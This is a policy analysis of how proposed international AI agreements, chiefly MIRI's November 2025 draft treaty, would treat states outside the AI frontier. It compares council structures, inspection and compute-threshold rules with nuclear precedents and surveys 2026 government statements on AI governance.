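On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. IAEA inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing started that morning. The targets included a tunnel network where diplomats believe the plant is located, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

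The evidence that declaring a site makes it a target is mixed, though a government watching this might conclude that it does. Nothing public shows that Israel or the United States learned the tunnels' location from Iran's declaration, and foreign intelligence services had found Natanz and Fordow while Iran was still hiding them. Secrecy did not protect Syria in 2007 either, when Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor.

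Declaring a nuclear site may not make an attack more likely, but a state gets no reliable protection in return, even if it cooperates. The United Arab Emirates has an Additional Protocol and a clean record, yet the IAEA (2026) reported that a drone strike in May 2026 damaged electrical equipment at its Barakah nuclear power plant and forced operators to use backup diesel generators.

India and Pakistan, by contrast, agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of those installations every January since 1992. Exchanging lists involves no inspections, and both countries also have nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Still, each government tells its main enemy where its nuclear sites are because the request for that information comes with a promise not to attack them.

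An AI agreement could borrow that exchange. Large data centers are hard to hide, so their addresses would often reveal little. An inspectorate's files would help an attacker more, because they could show details such as which building held the most advanced chips and which substation supplied it. A rule against attacking declared sites would reassure host states if every party had to respond to a breach in the same way, whoever committed it. If a leading power could veto the response, a state outside the frontier would have good reason to discount the promise.

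The agreement should also specify what happens to verification during a war. Inspectors might leave while fighting continued, but the state would still have to submit written reports by fixed dates, and sealed meters could keep recording if they survived. An independent technical team could decide when a site was safe to enter, with a deadline for the first visit after that. Iran's safeguards agreement has no such procedure, so the IAEA and Iran are arguing about one while 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for.

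## Who would be inspected under a drafted AI agreement

The two objections can only be tested on a draft AI agreement. One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a research proposal. Scher and colleagues write that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist, and they call many of its numbers best guesses.

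Papers on AI verification tend to focus on methods. For instance, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposed agreements and leaves out papers on institutional design. The MIRI draft covers both methods and institutional design in its fifteen articles, so a government outside the frontier can look up who may inspect it and who may refuse it something.

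### A council of two

The draft puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its initial members. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. It also appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips and checks data centers. The Council can act only if both members agree, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

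The authors say the Council could later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands might qualify, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Most states outside the frontier have no such leverage. Both existing members would also have to consent to a new one, because any change to the governance structure is an amendment, which only the Council can make. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China.

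The MIRI draft's amendment rule is harsher than the NPT's. An NPT amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. Under the MIRI draft, an amendment takes effect as soon as the two Council members agree on it. Other parties may send recommendations, but the Council can ignore them. A state that signed would therefore consent in advance to duties it had not seen. That might still count as consent under the reasoning of the *Wimbledon* judgment, but the state would have given up most of its protection against inspectors gaining more powers later.

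Council members would also pay the coalition's whole regular budget. This would help a poor country, but the country would still have to pay for a domestic agency to enforce the research restrictions, and the draft does not settle who would pay to move its chips.

### What every party must declare

Each party must declare any cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party must find all such clusters, put them in declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities and connections, with serial numbers where available. It must update the register at least every 90 days. MIRI's timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters, so some governments would probably miss the deadline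 without trying to hide anything.

The state must then accept continuous verification at these facilities. The technical body may use resident inspectors, cameras, power meters or devices on the chips, including a remote switch that lets the Council disable the chips. If the technical body decides it cannot verify what the chips are doing, the state must turn them off. A shutdown could be serious for a small country with only one large site, although the draft allows lighter checks where national security is at stake.

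Inspectors need to be on site because the alternatives are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on technology, such as meters built into chips, that is not yet good enough for governance. Scher and colleagues expect secure devices of this kind to take another two to five years to develop.

The draft also requires approval and monitoring for training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP and bans runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at $10^{23}$ FLOP.

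### A 10-hour training run

Suppose a state outside the frontier joins the agreement. Its one data center has 2,000 H100-equivalents, which are worth about $62 million at 2025 prices and make up roughly 0.01% of the world's AI compute. A national university wants to train a language model that works well in the country's own languages. The model will have 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and will be trained on 1.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

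Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

$$C \approx 6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.7 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is a small run. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 40 times as much compute.

Scher and colleagues assume that chips do 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, which comes to about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second for one H100. The state's cluster would then perform about $2 \times 10^{18}$ per second:

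| Training compute | Time on this cluster | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 1.4 hours | Approval and monitoring required above this |
| $7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | 10 hours | The university's model |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 14 hours | Ban on further training of an existing model |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 6 days | Ban on training any model |

These speeds are optimistic. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak, everything would take about two and a half times as long. Either way, a cluster that is tiny by world standards could break the ban within about two weeks, which is a reason to monitor it. But the state would also need permission for any run longer than a few hours.

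The university needs several approvals before it can start:

1. The technical body must approve the delivery of the chips, after at least 14 days' notice. There is a presumption of approval for sales between parties, but either power can veto.
2. The technical body must have a reliable way of verifying how the data center uses its chips.
3. The technical body must receive a report with all the training code and get supervised access to all the training data. It may refuse the run if the access is inadequate.
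4. Every training method must be on a whitelist that the technical body maintains, again subject to either power's veto.
5. An American inspector at the data center must approve the run in writing.
6. A Chinese inspector at the data center must do the same.

Either inspector may withhold approval or demand changes. They have to compare the code with the whitelist, but the draft doesn't limit refusals to code that fails this check, and it sets no deadline. If the American inspector approved a run in India and refused a similar one in Pakistan, Pakistan would have no published criteria to check the decision against. It would suspect a double standard even if the inspector had a good reason.

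During the training run, the technical body may request copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. It may also request the finished model. The draft is unclear about who else gets these copies. Article XIII bars parties from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A state worried about secrecy would want to know which article prevails.

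### What the state could ask of the two powers

The approval rule also applies to the United States and China. An American company would need a Chinese inspector's signature to train a model above $10^{22}$ FLOP, and a Chinese company would need an American inspector's. No nuclear-weapon state accepts anything close to this under the NPT.

Even so, the two powers would be in a better position than everyone else, because each needs the consent of one foreign government and every other party needs the consent of two. If China unreasonably refused an American run, the United States could refuse the next Chinese one. The state with 2,000 H100-equivalents has no inspector in either country and no power to refuse either country's runs.

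A state outside the frontier that joined the agreement could question another party's compliance, and that party would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The state could also attend a review conference every three years and send a representative to the division that decides which AI research to restrict, though the United States or China could veto the division's decisions. It would have no right to see the reports on American and Chinese training runs, but the Council could show them to selected parties.

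The state could also ask for a challenge inspection in the United States or China. The Council would have to approve it by consensus, so each power could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues say they modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they changed the approval rule, which is the most important part for a small state. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it.

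A challenge inspection in a third country also needs both the United States and China to agree, which gives some protection to a close ally of either. Japan could hope for an American veto and Pakistan for a Chinese one, but a non-aligned state could not count on either.

### Staying out and leaving

A state that does not sign would not have to accept inspections, but it would have trouble getting chips. Article VI sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties. Parties would also need authorization to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometer or finer technology, which on a literal reading includes the processors in most phones and laptops. Non-parties could still rent computing power in a party's data centers, though parties could end this too.

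The NPT is less strict with non-parties, which can still buy nuclear material if they accept safeguards on it. The MIRI draft has no provision for a non-party to buy a few thousand chips and admit inspectors only to the building that holds them. It treats access to chips as a reason to join and suggests sanctions if persuasion fails.

If there is credible evidence that any state, even a non-party, is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits, Article XII allows a party to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment as a last resort. Article II presumes that a developer has this aim if it breaks the training limits without authorization. A country that secretly trained a medical model with $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP could therefore become a lawful target under the agreement, even though it could have asked for an exemption.

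The Council reviews each attack afterwards. Because it decides by consensus, the United States could block a finding that an American attack was unjustified. The paper also states that chips gathered in a few places are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". This would worry a government that had watched the bombing of Iran's declared nuclear sites.

Leaving the agreement would also be difficult. The draft requires twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. During that time the departing state must hand its covered chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to a custodian the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. The rule applies equally to every state, but nobody could make the United States ship most of the world's AI chips abroad, so the clause would mainly keep smaller states from leaving.

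Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a similar limit on training compute and recommends only four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken. A signatory could then respond if an outsider began to catch up. Finke also warns that parties are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, so even someone who cares only about safety has a practical reason to take the sovereignty objection seriously.

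### Equal limits, unequal control

The MIRI draft does well on unequal permission, the first of the four forms of unequal treatment. Everyone faces the same ban on training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and nobody is exempt for what they did before a certain date. The ban would restrict the leaders most. Developers had trained 50 to 100 models above that level by mid-2025, and American and Chinese companies would have to give up the training runs they compete on. The imaginary university could still train its 7-billion-parameter model with the inspectors' agreement.

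This equality has two gaps. First, the leaders keep the advantage of their existing models, as they would under any single ceiling, and may continue to adjust them with runs of up to $10^{23}$ FLOP. Anyone can use the models whose weights are already public, but the others stay with their owners. Second, the technical body may permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving vehicles. Each of the two powers can veto these exceptions, so their governments would control who got them.

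The inspection rules are nearly equal too. They cover any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, wherever it is, and the United States would have by far the most to declare. The main exceptions are that the United States and China could block challenge inspections at home and would control who does the inspecting. American and Chinese officials would approve training runs, interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, and possibly sit as auditors inside foreign organizations. A researcher in Nairobi might have to answer questions from both governments, though Kenyan officials could attend.

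The MIRI draft removes most of the special rights that the NPT gives five states, but it is most unequal in its decision-making, which it puts under the control of two states. China and Russia could not stop the IAEA Board from reporting Iran to the Security Council in 2026, but under the draft's rules China alone could have stopped an equivalent decision.

Members get easier access to chips, and the preamble mentions preserving access to AI's benefits, but no article requires the two powers to share what they have.

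Under Trivedi's test of applying each clause to every state, the problem is the power to refuse training runs. If the United States accepted the $10^{24}$ limit, it would accept it for everyone, but it would not let inspectors from every other party refuse its runs. No country could accept that, because hardly any run would start if nearly two hundred governments could each refuse it. An agreement could instead give the power to refuse to an agency that answers to all the parties, and then no state would have to hold it.

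### The case for starting with two powers

The paper's main argument is that there can be no agreement without the United States and China. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Neither country would stop without being able to check the other, so the draft lets each gather its own evidence and gives both everything the technical body learns. The paper also argues that an agreement is quicker to change when fewer parties have to consent.

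Both arguments have some force, but they do not justify all the rights in the draft. Each power is indispensable to the agreement, which explains why it needs a veto over the basic limits and a right to inspect the other. This also explains why both would want to see what happens in third countries, since Japan could train a model for the United States and Pakistan could do the same for China. They could monitor this by reading the reports and watching the site, without a right to refuse a 10-hour run at a university in a third country.

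The argument from speed is weaker. The head of the technical body can already tighten limits immediately in an emergency. After that, the decision goes to two rivals who must both agree. A larger council that votes by majority may debate longer, but no single member can block a decision.

The paper's reasoning also gives other states a claim to be heard. It estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would reach their level in a couple of years. Other countries' cooperation would therefore soon become indispensable too.

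The bargaining power this gives a small state depends on where the chips are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) note that concentrating compute, for instance through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. The leading powers could therefore weaken other states' position by keeping chips away from them. But Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers might spread a forbidden training run over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. The leading powers would then need many more governments to cooperate.

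Critics of similar plans have focused on control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that, without multilateral institutions, checks built into hardware could become infrastructure that the Global South "can use but cannot govern". That describes the university's position under the MIRI draft well. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, which responds to a plan for a closed group of democracies by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that a system excluding much of the world will struggle with verification and legitimacy. Any state can join under the MIRI draft, so this criticism applies only to the draft's Council.

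How the agreement is reached could also cause resentment. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, the United States and China first exchange information, then lead the negotiations on limits and test the verification methods. Some other countries make commitments along the way, and more join once there is an agreement. Governments outside the frontier could then complain, as Trivedi did about the NPT, that they saw the text only after the leading powers had worked on it.

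### Two drafts that share out power differently

The MIRI draft's technical rules can work with a different council. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording, but creates an agency modeled on the one that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention.

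| | Scher and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | 15 members: 5 permanent, 10 elected |
| Council decisions | Consensus | Mostly by majority, with no veto |
| Role of other parties | May make recommendations | One vote each in a conference that sets policy and elects 10 Council members |
| Clusters to declare | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Above 16 H100-equivalents |
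| Run of $7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | May start if the agency does not respond within 30 days |
| Reports on training runs | Go to both powers | Stay with the agency unless it finds a violation |
| Regular budget | Council members pay | All parties pay, on a scale derived from the UN's |

The university would still have to submit its code and give supervised access to its data. It might also have to wait 30 days to start a 10-hour run. The agency could extend that wait, though the state could appeal against excessive delays. But the university would deal with an international agency instead of two foreign governments, and its own government would have a vote on the agency's policy.

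The book's treaty is also unequal, because it gives permanent council seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Russia, France and Britain are among them for reasons unrelated to AI. The permanent members have no veto, though, and the ten elected members can outvote them, so the council could order a challenge inspection in the United States against American wishes.

That makes the treaty fairer and harder for the two leading powers to accept. According to its notes, a deal between only the United States and China might limit their autonomy less, but the text is meant for a world in which many governments already see the danger and want to join.

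A third proposal, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, describes an agreement that would start without either superpower. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, a threshold the European Union and India together would roughly meet. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders and impose heavier penalties on countries that pursued dangerous AI research. These measures are meant to put enough pressure on the superpowers that they eventually join.

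For verification, the proposal suggests rules such as Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft. The coalition could not copy these rules unchanged, because Article IV of the November 2025 text requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve training runs. It would have to decide who would replace those inspectors before it could inspect anyone.

The middle-power plan gives a say to states that have none in MIRI's Council, but a small country might still have little influence. Brazil or Germany could help write the rules, while a poorer state that wanted to buy chips from members would face another agreement written by larger countries. If the United States and China refused to join, it would also face pressure from both the coalition and the superpowers. A coalition with 20% of the world's economy could harm a small outsider economically long before it could force either superpower to admit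 an inspector.

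## What governments outside the frontier have said about AI rules

No government has yet had to respond to a treaty like MIRI's. The nearest evidence of how states outside the frontier would react is what they say about AI rules in general. At the United Nations in September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes these figures to Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate.

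A government might object to being excluded from decisions, denied technology, limited in what it may develop, or inspected at all. Negotiators need to know which, because a vote in a council could satisfy a government that feels excluded but not one that wants no limits.

### Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, called for slower development of the most advanced models. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took the calls seriously but warned at a Security Council meeting on 23 September that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

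Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports Pakistan's argument that existing divides would widen if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held the others back, and that a safety policy could become a way to exclude others from the technology. Pakistan also argued that because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

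Dar objected to a slowdown that a few countries design and enforce by withholding technology, not to slowing AI development itself. The MIRI draft proposes something close to this. The draft's Council has two members, and parties to the agreement would normally refuse to sell AI chips to anyone outside it. Dar might accept the same training limits from a body in which Pakistan had a vote.

### What other governments objected to

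| Objection | Who raised it in September 2026 | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from decisions | Barbados, DR Congo, Pakistan, South Africa | A part in writing the rules |
| Denial or lack of technology | Bangladesh, DR Congo, Pakistan | Access to technology, skills and funding |
| Limits on development | Argentina, India, Nigeria | Freedom to build and use AI |
| Inspection itself | None found | – |

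Several governments complained about being excluded from shaping AI rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, asked for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a stake in the rules.

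These speakers assume there will be rules and are arguing about who writes them. Trivedi made a similar complaint about the drafting of the NPT. An open negotiating conference would meet Mottley's fairly modest demand, even if the leading powers got most of what they wanted, but an agreement that two powers could later amend on their own would not.

Most of the complaints about technology are about poverty. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, supported a proposed fund to build up AI skills and capacity. Dar was instead worried about deliberate restrictions. An inspection agreement would not have caused the shortages Bangladesh and Congo describe, but it could make them worse, for instance by adding months of paperwork to every chip purchase.

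The three governments that resisted limits had different reasons. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivering a statement for President Bola Tinubu, said "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", but acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued that government control of AI gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He objects to regulation itself, so equal treatment would not satisfy him.

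India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, asserted "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including by developing its own models. This resembles the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the NPT, which does not extend to weapons. An AI agreement would need a similar line between ordinary models and those too dangerous for anyone to train. It is unclear from his statement whether India would accept such a line. A ban on training above $10^{24}$ FLOP would test this directly, because it would prevent every country from building a competitive frontier model.

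Speeches to the General Assembly are an imperfect guide to what a government would do in a negotiation. India's ambassador privately called one of his government's public objections to the NPT "purely tactical", and some of the speakers in 2026 may also have had motives they did not state. But the speeches do show which arguments a government thinks will win support.

### Why silence on inspection proves little

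No government outside the frontier appears to have objected publicly to international inspection of AI as such. This is weak evidence that they would accept it, because no one has presented them with a treaty that includes inspections. The non-aligned states developed their detailed complaints about leaks, special inspections and the Additional Protocol over decades of dealing with the IAEA.

Some governments have asked for something close to inspection. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway, both outside the frontier, launched a *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They asked for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and suggested exploring an international institution. According to the Norwegian government, 22 leaders supported the call at its launch. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the UN General Assembly that countries must build the capacity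 to audit AI models (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

AI verification checks would fall mainly on companies in the United States and China. A government elsewhere can want inspectors in California and still refuse to let them into its own defense ministry's data center.

So far, there is much more evidence of governments raising the discrimination objection than the sovereignty objection. Several have complained about unequal voice and access. The sovereignty objection to AI inspectors is still mostly a prediction based on how states have responded to nuclear inspectors.

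### Governments that want stronger rules

Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, said a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and urged countries to move faster toward a UN convention. A convention would bind the states that joined it, but he did not specify what it would limit or how compliance would be checked. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called it an "unforgivable historical omission" not to address the regulation of AI and big technology companies.

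Pakistan, which warned about gatekeeping, is also one of the clearer supporters of binding limits on AI, at least on weapons. In September 2025 its defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council that AI applications without meaningful human control "should be prohibited", according to APP, Pakistan's state news agency. In November 2026 the government insisted that decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control (Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026)).

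UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for more than most governments have. In September he called for a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. On 23 November he asked countries to develop it within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight could mean anything from a committee that reads company reports to a body with inspectors, so governments that support it may have different things in mind.

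The bluntest rejection came from the United States, a leading power. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times. In February his government had also voted against appointing the 40 members of a UN scientific panel on AI. The vote was 117 to 2 with two abstentions, and Yeni Şafak's *UN establishes global AI scientific panel; US votes no, Türkiye secures seat* (2026) lists Paraguay as the other opponent.

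The panel only assesses existing research, so voting for it commits a government to very little. Still, the vote would make it hard for an American negotiator to blame developing countries for blocking AI oversight.

Mahmood (2026), a Pakistani columnist, doubts in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that unequal powers can make a deal. He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their weapons only when they were roughly equal or when one side had concluded that it could not win. The agreements he cites, such as New START, set the same ceiling for both countries. He adds that some American policymakers want to extend their country's lead over China before negotiating.

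Unlike treaties between two rivals, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) joined very unequal states, and nearly every country signed it. The weaker parties have resented its terms for more than fifty years. This precedent suggests that an unequal AI agreement is possible but would face continual complaints.

### The New Delhi summit and the Paris Call

The governments had already shown their preference for access over limits at the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. The summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the first in a developing country. Its declaration set out voluntary cooperation on matters such as access to AI resources, skills, science and economic growth.

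*For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, counts how often each summit's declaration mentioned AI safety (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). Mentions fell from 15 at Bletchley to 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi, where the declaration used the phrase "secure and trusted AI". Over the same period, the number of countries endorsing a declaration rose from 28 to 92.

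Britain and the United States had both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025, and both endorsed the New Delhi text. A working group at the summit also proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems in developing countries, so it would be wrong to say that developing countries removed safety from the agenda. The declaration probably drew so many endorsements because it required very little of its signatories.

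In a May 2026 policy brief, the South Centre, an intergovernmental research organization of developing countries, also complains of exclusion. It says the growing number of AI meetings has produced a system that "marginalises many developing countries' priorities", and presents New Delhi as a better model. It notes that the New Delhi declaration calls for cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty". It wants the UN to bring the competing processes together through its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in 2026 and has a place for every state.

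A much smaller group signed a more specific promise, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. The signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

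The Paris Call is weak evidence of what states outside the frontier would accept. A signatory like Canada gives up almost nothing, because the testing applies to developers, most of which are in other countries. The short list of signatories also doesn't prove that the governments that didn't sign all oppose outside testing.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments that feel excluded from Western-led AI rules have an alternative in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives WAICO's aims as international cooperation and governance that make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

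Ten of the first countries to sign the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization were African and 12 were Asian (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). They included Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus, Russia and Serbia also signed. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Qianlong, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

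Countries that sign the agreement still have to ratify it, and in November China became the first to do so. Its foreign ministry said the organization was still being set up and promised to concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries.

A government can join WAICO without opposing the West. Ethiopia's technology ministry gave digital transformation and technology cooperation as its reasons for joining, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Brazil joined WAICO and also signed a declaration on UN reform with the European Union, Canada and India. In a single speech, Dar praised WAICO, warned against fragmented AI governance and asked for universal forums under the UN. These governments seem to be keeping several options open.

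The 38 members are also unlikely to act as one bloc. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sort developing countries into four groups:

- Most African Union members put development first.
- Southeast Asian states try to balance competing sets of rules.
- India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want to shape rules and keep their autonomy.
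- Small island states mostly work through regional and international organizations.

The report predicts loose cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable compute and open models. Leaders within its groups still have large disagreements. For example, Lula wants stronger regulation, while Jaishankar stresses each nation's right to its own models.

### How much a refusal would matter

States outside the United States and China hold only about 18% of the world's AI compute, so an agreement might work without most of them, depending on how strict its limits are. The table shows how many H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, it would take to reach each limit in 100 days.

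| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 290 | 0.002% |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 2,900 | 0.02% |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 29,000 | 0.2% |
| $10^{27}$ FLOP | 290,000 | 2% |

The shares use Stanford HAI's estimate of world AI compute. If the limit were $10^{27}$ FLOP, few countries outside the two leading powers would have enough chips in one place to break the rule. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, a university could break it with a few hundred chips. States outside the frontier would therefore have the most leverage over the strictest agreements.

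A state's refusal to join would matter most if it already had chips. India announced at the New Delhi summit that it aimed to have 100,000 AI chips by the end of 2026. If each matched an H100 and India could use them together, they would perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in about a month. By contrast, Cai and Guan cite a count of about 260 data centers in all of Africa, less than 6% of the American total. A refusal by India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates would probably create a larger gap in verification than a refusal by dozens of poorer countries, though the poorer countries' refusal would do more to weaken the agreement's claim to represent the world.

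A state could also join with a **reservation**, a statement that a particular clause does not apply to it. International law allows this unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. A reservation that kept inspectors out of government data centers would be serious under a low limit, because a single data center could hold a few hundred chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, but the United States still passed a law letting its president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. An AI agreement would need to stop leading powers from doing the same before other states could be expected to accept a ban on reservations.

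**Delay** is easier, since a government can sign an agreement, receive praise for it and never bring it into force, as Malaysia and Tunisia have done with their Additional Protocols. One slow government does little harm if the agreement can start without it. If the text requires particular countries to ratify first, any one of them can block it, which is why the 1996 nuclear test ban has still not entered into force. Delay also does more harm in AI than in nuclear energy, because a country can install thousands of chips in much less time than it takes to build a reactor.

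WAICO could become a rival institution if China stayed out of an inspection agreement and used WAICO to supply chips and models to other countries that had refused to join. If China joined the agreement, it would have a strong reason to prevent this, since any forbidden training by a WAICO member would threaten China too. WAICO's stated aims don't conflict with inspections, and a state could belong to both WAICO and the agreement.

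**Open-weight models**, whose weights anyone can download, would reduce the pressure on a state to join. A government that already has a good model can keep using it in schools and hospitals without anyone's permission, as long as it has chips to run it on. This weakens a threat to cut off access to AI, but does not by itself undermine a limit on training. The advantage would also fade, because most developers able to train better models are in the United States and China, and an agreement between the two could stop them from releasing stronger weights.

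While both powers enforced the agreement, a country that refused inspection would get little help from other chip suppliers. Cai and Guan point out that production of advanced AI chips depends heavily on a handful of manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan. The country could buy from smugglers, but probably not enough chips for a $10^{27}$ FLOP run. If China stayed outside the agreement and sold its own chips freely, refusing would become much easier.

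Congo and South Africa hinted at leverage further up the supply chain when they linked AI to their critical minerals at the General Assembly. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but withholding it would hurt battery makers long before it interrupted AI training, because data centers already have their chips and can draw on existing stocks. The threat might still help Congo get a better deal, especially from a government that needs its minerals for other industries.

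## Host-state authority over foreign-operated AI data centers

A state that refuses an AI agreement may still have foreign officials checking how data centers on its territory use their chips, because the country that supplies the chips can make such checks a condition of sale. Several states outside the frontier already host data centers on these terms. These arrangements, based on export licenses and contracts rather than a treaty, are the closest thing today to intrusive AI verification.

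### Four kinds of control

A dispute in Malaysia shows how many parties can be involved in one data center. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a site in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The data center belongs to YTL, a Malaysian group. Speedmatrix is the local unit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and the chips' supplier is American. Megaspeed denies helping anyone get around American export controls.

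| Control | Who has it | What it allows | Main source of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | The host state | Entering with a warrant, refusing permits, cutting off electricity | The host's criminal, customs, planning and data laws |
| Ownership | Whoever owns the building or the chips | Selling, leasing or closing them | Property and contract law, plus any investment treaty that limits seizure |
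| Operation | The company that runs the machines | Deciding who logs in, keeping records, stopping a job | Contracts, the host's laws and the laws of the operator's home country |
| Supply | The chipmaker and its government | Refusing more chips, software or repairs | Export-control law |

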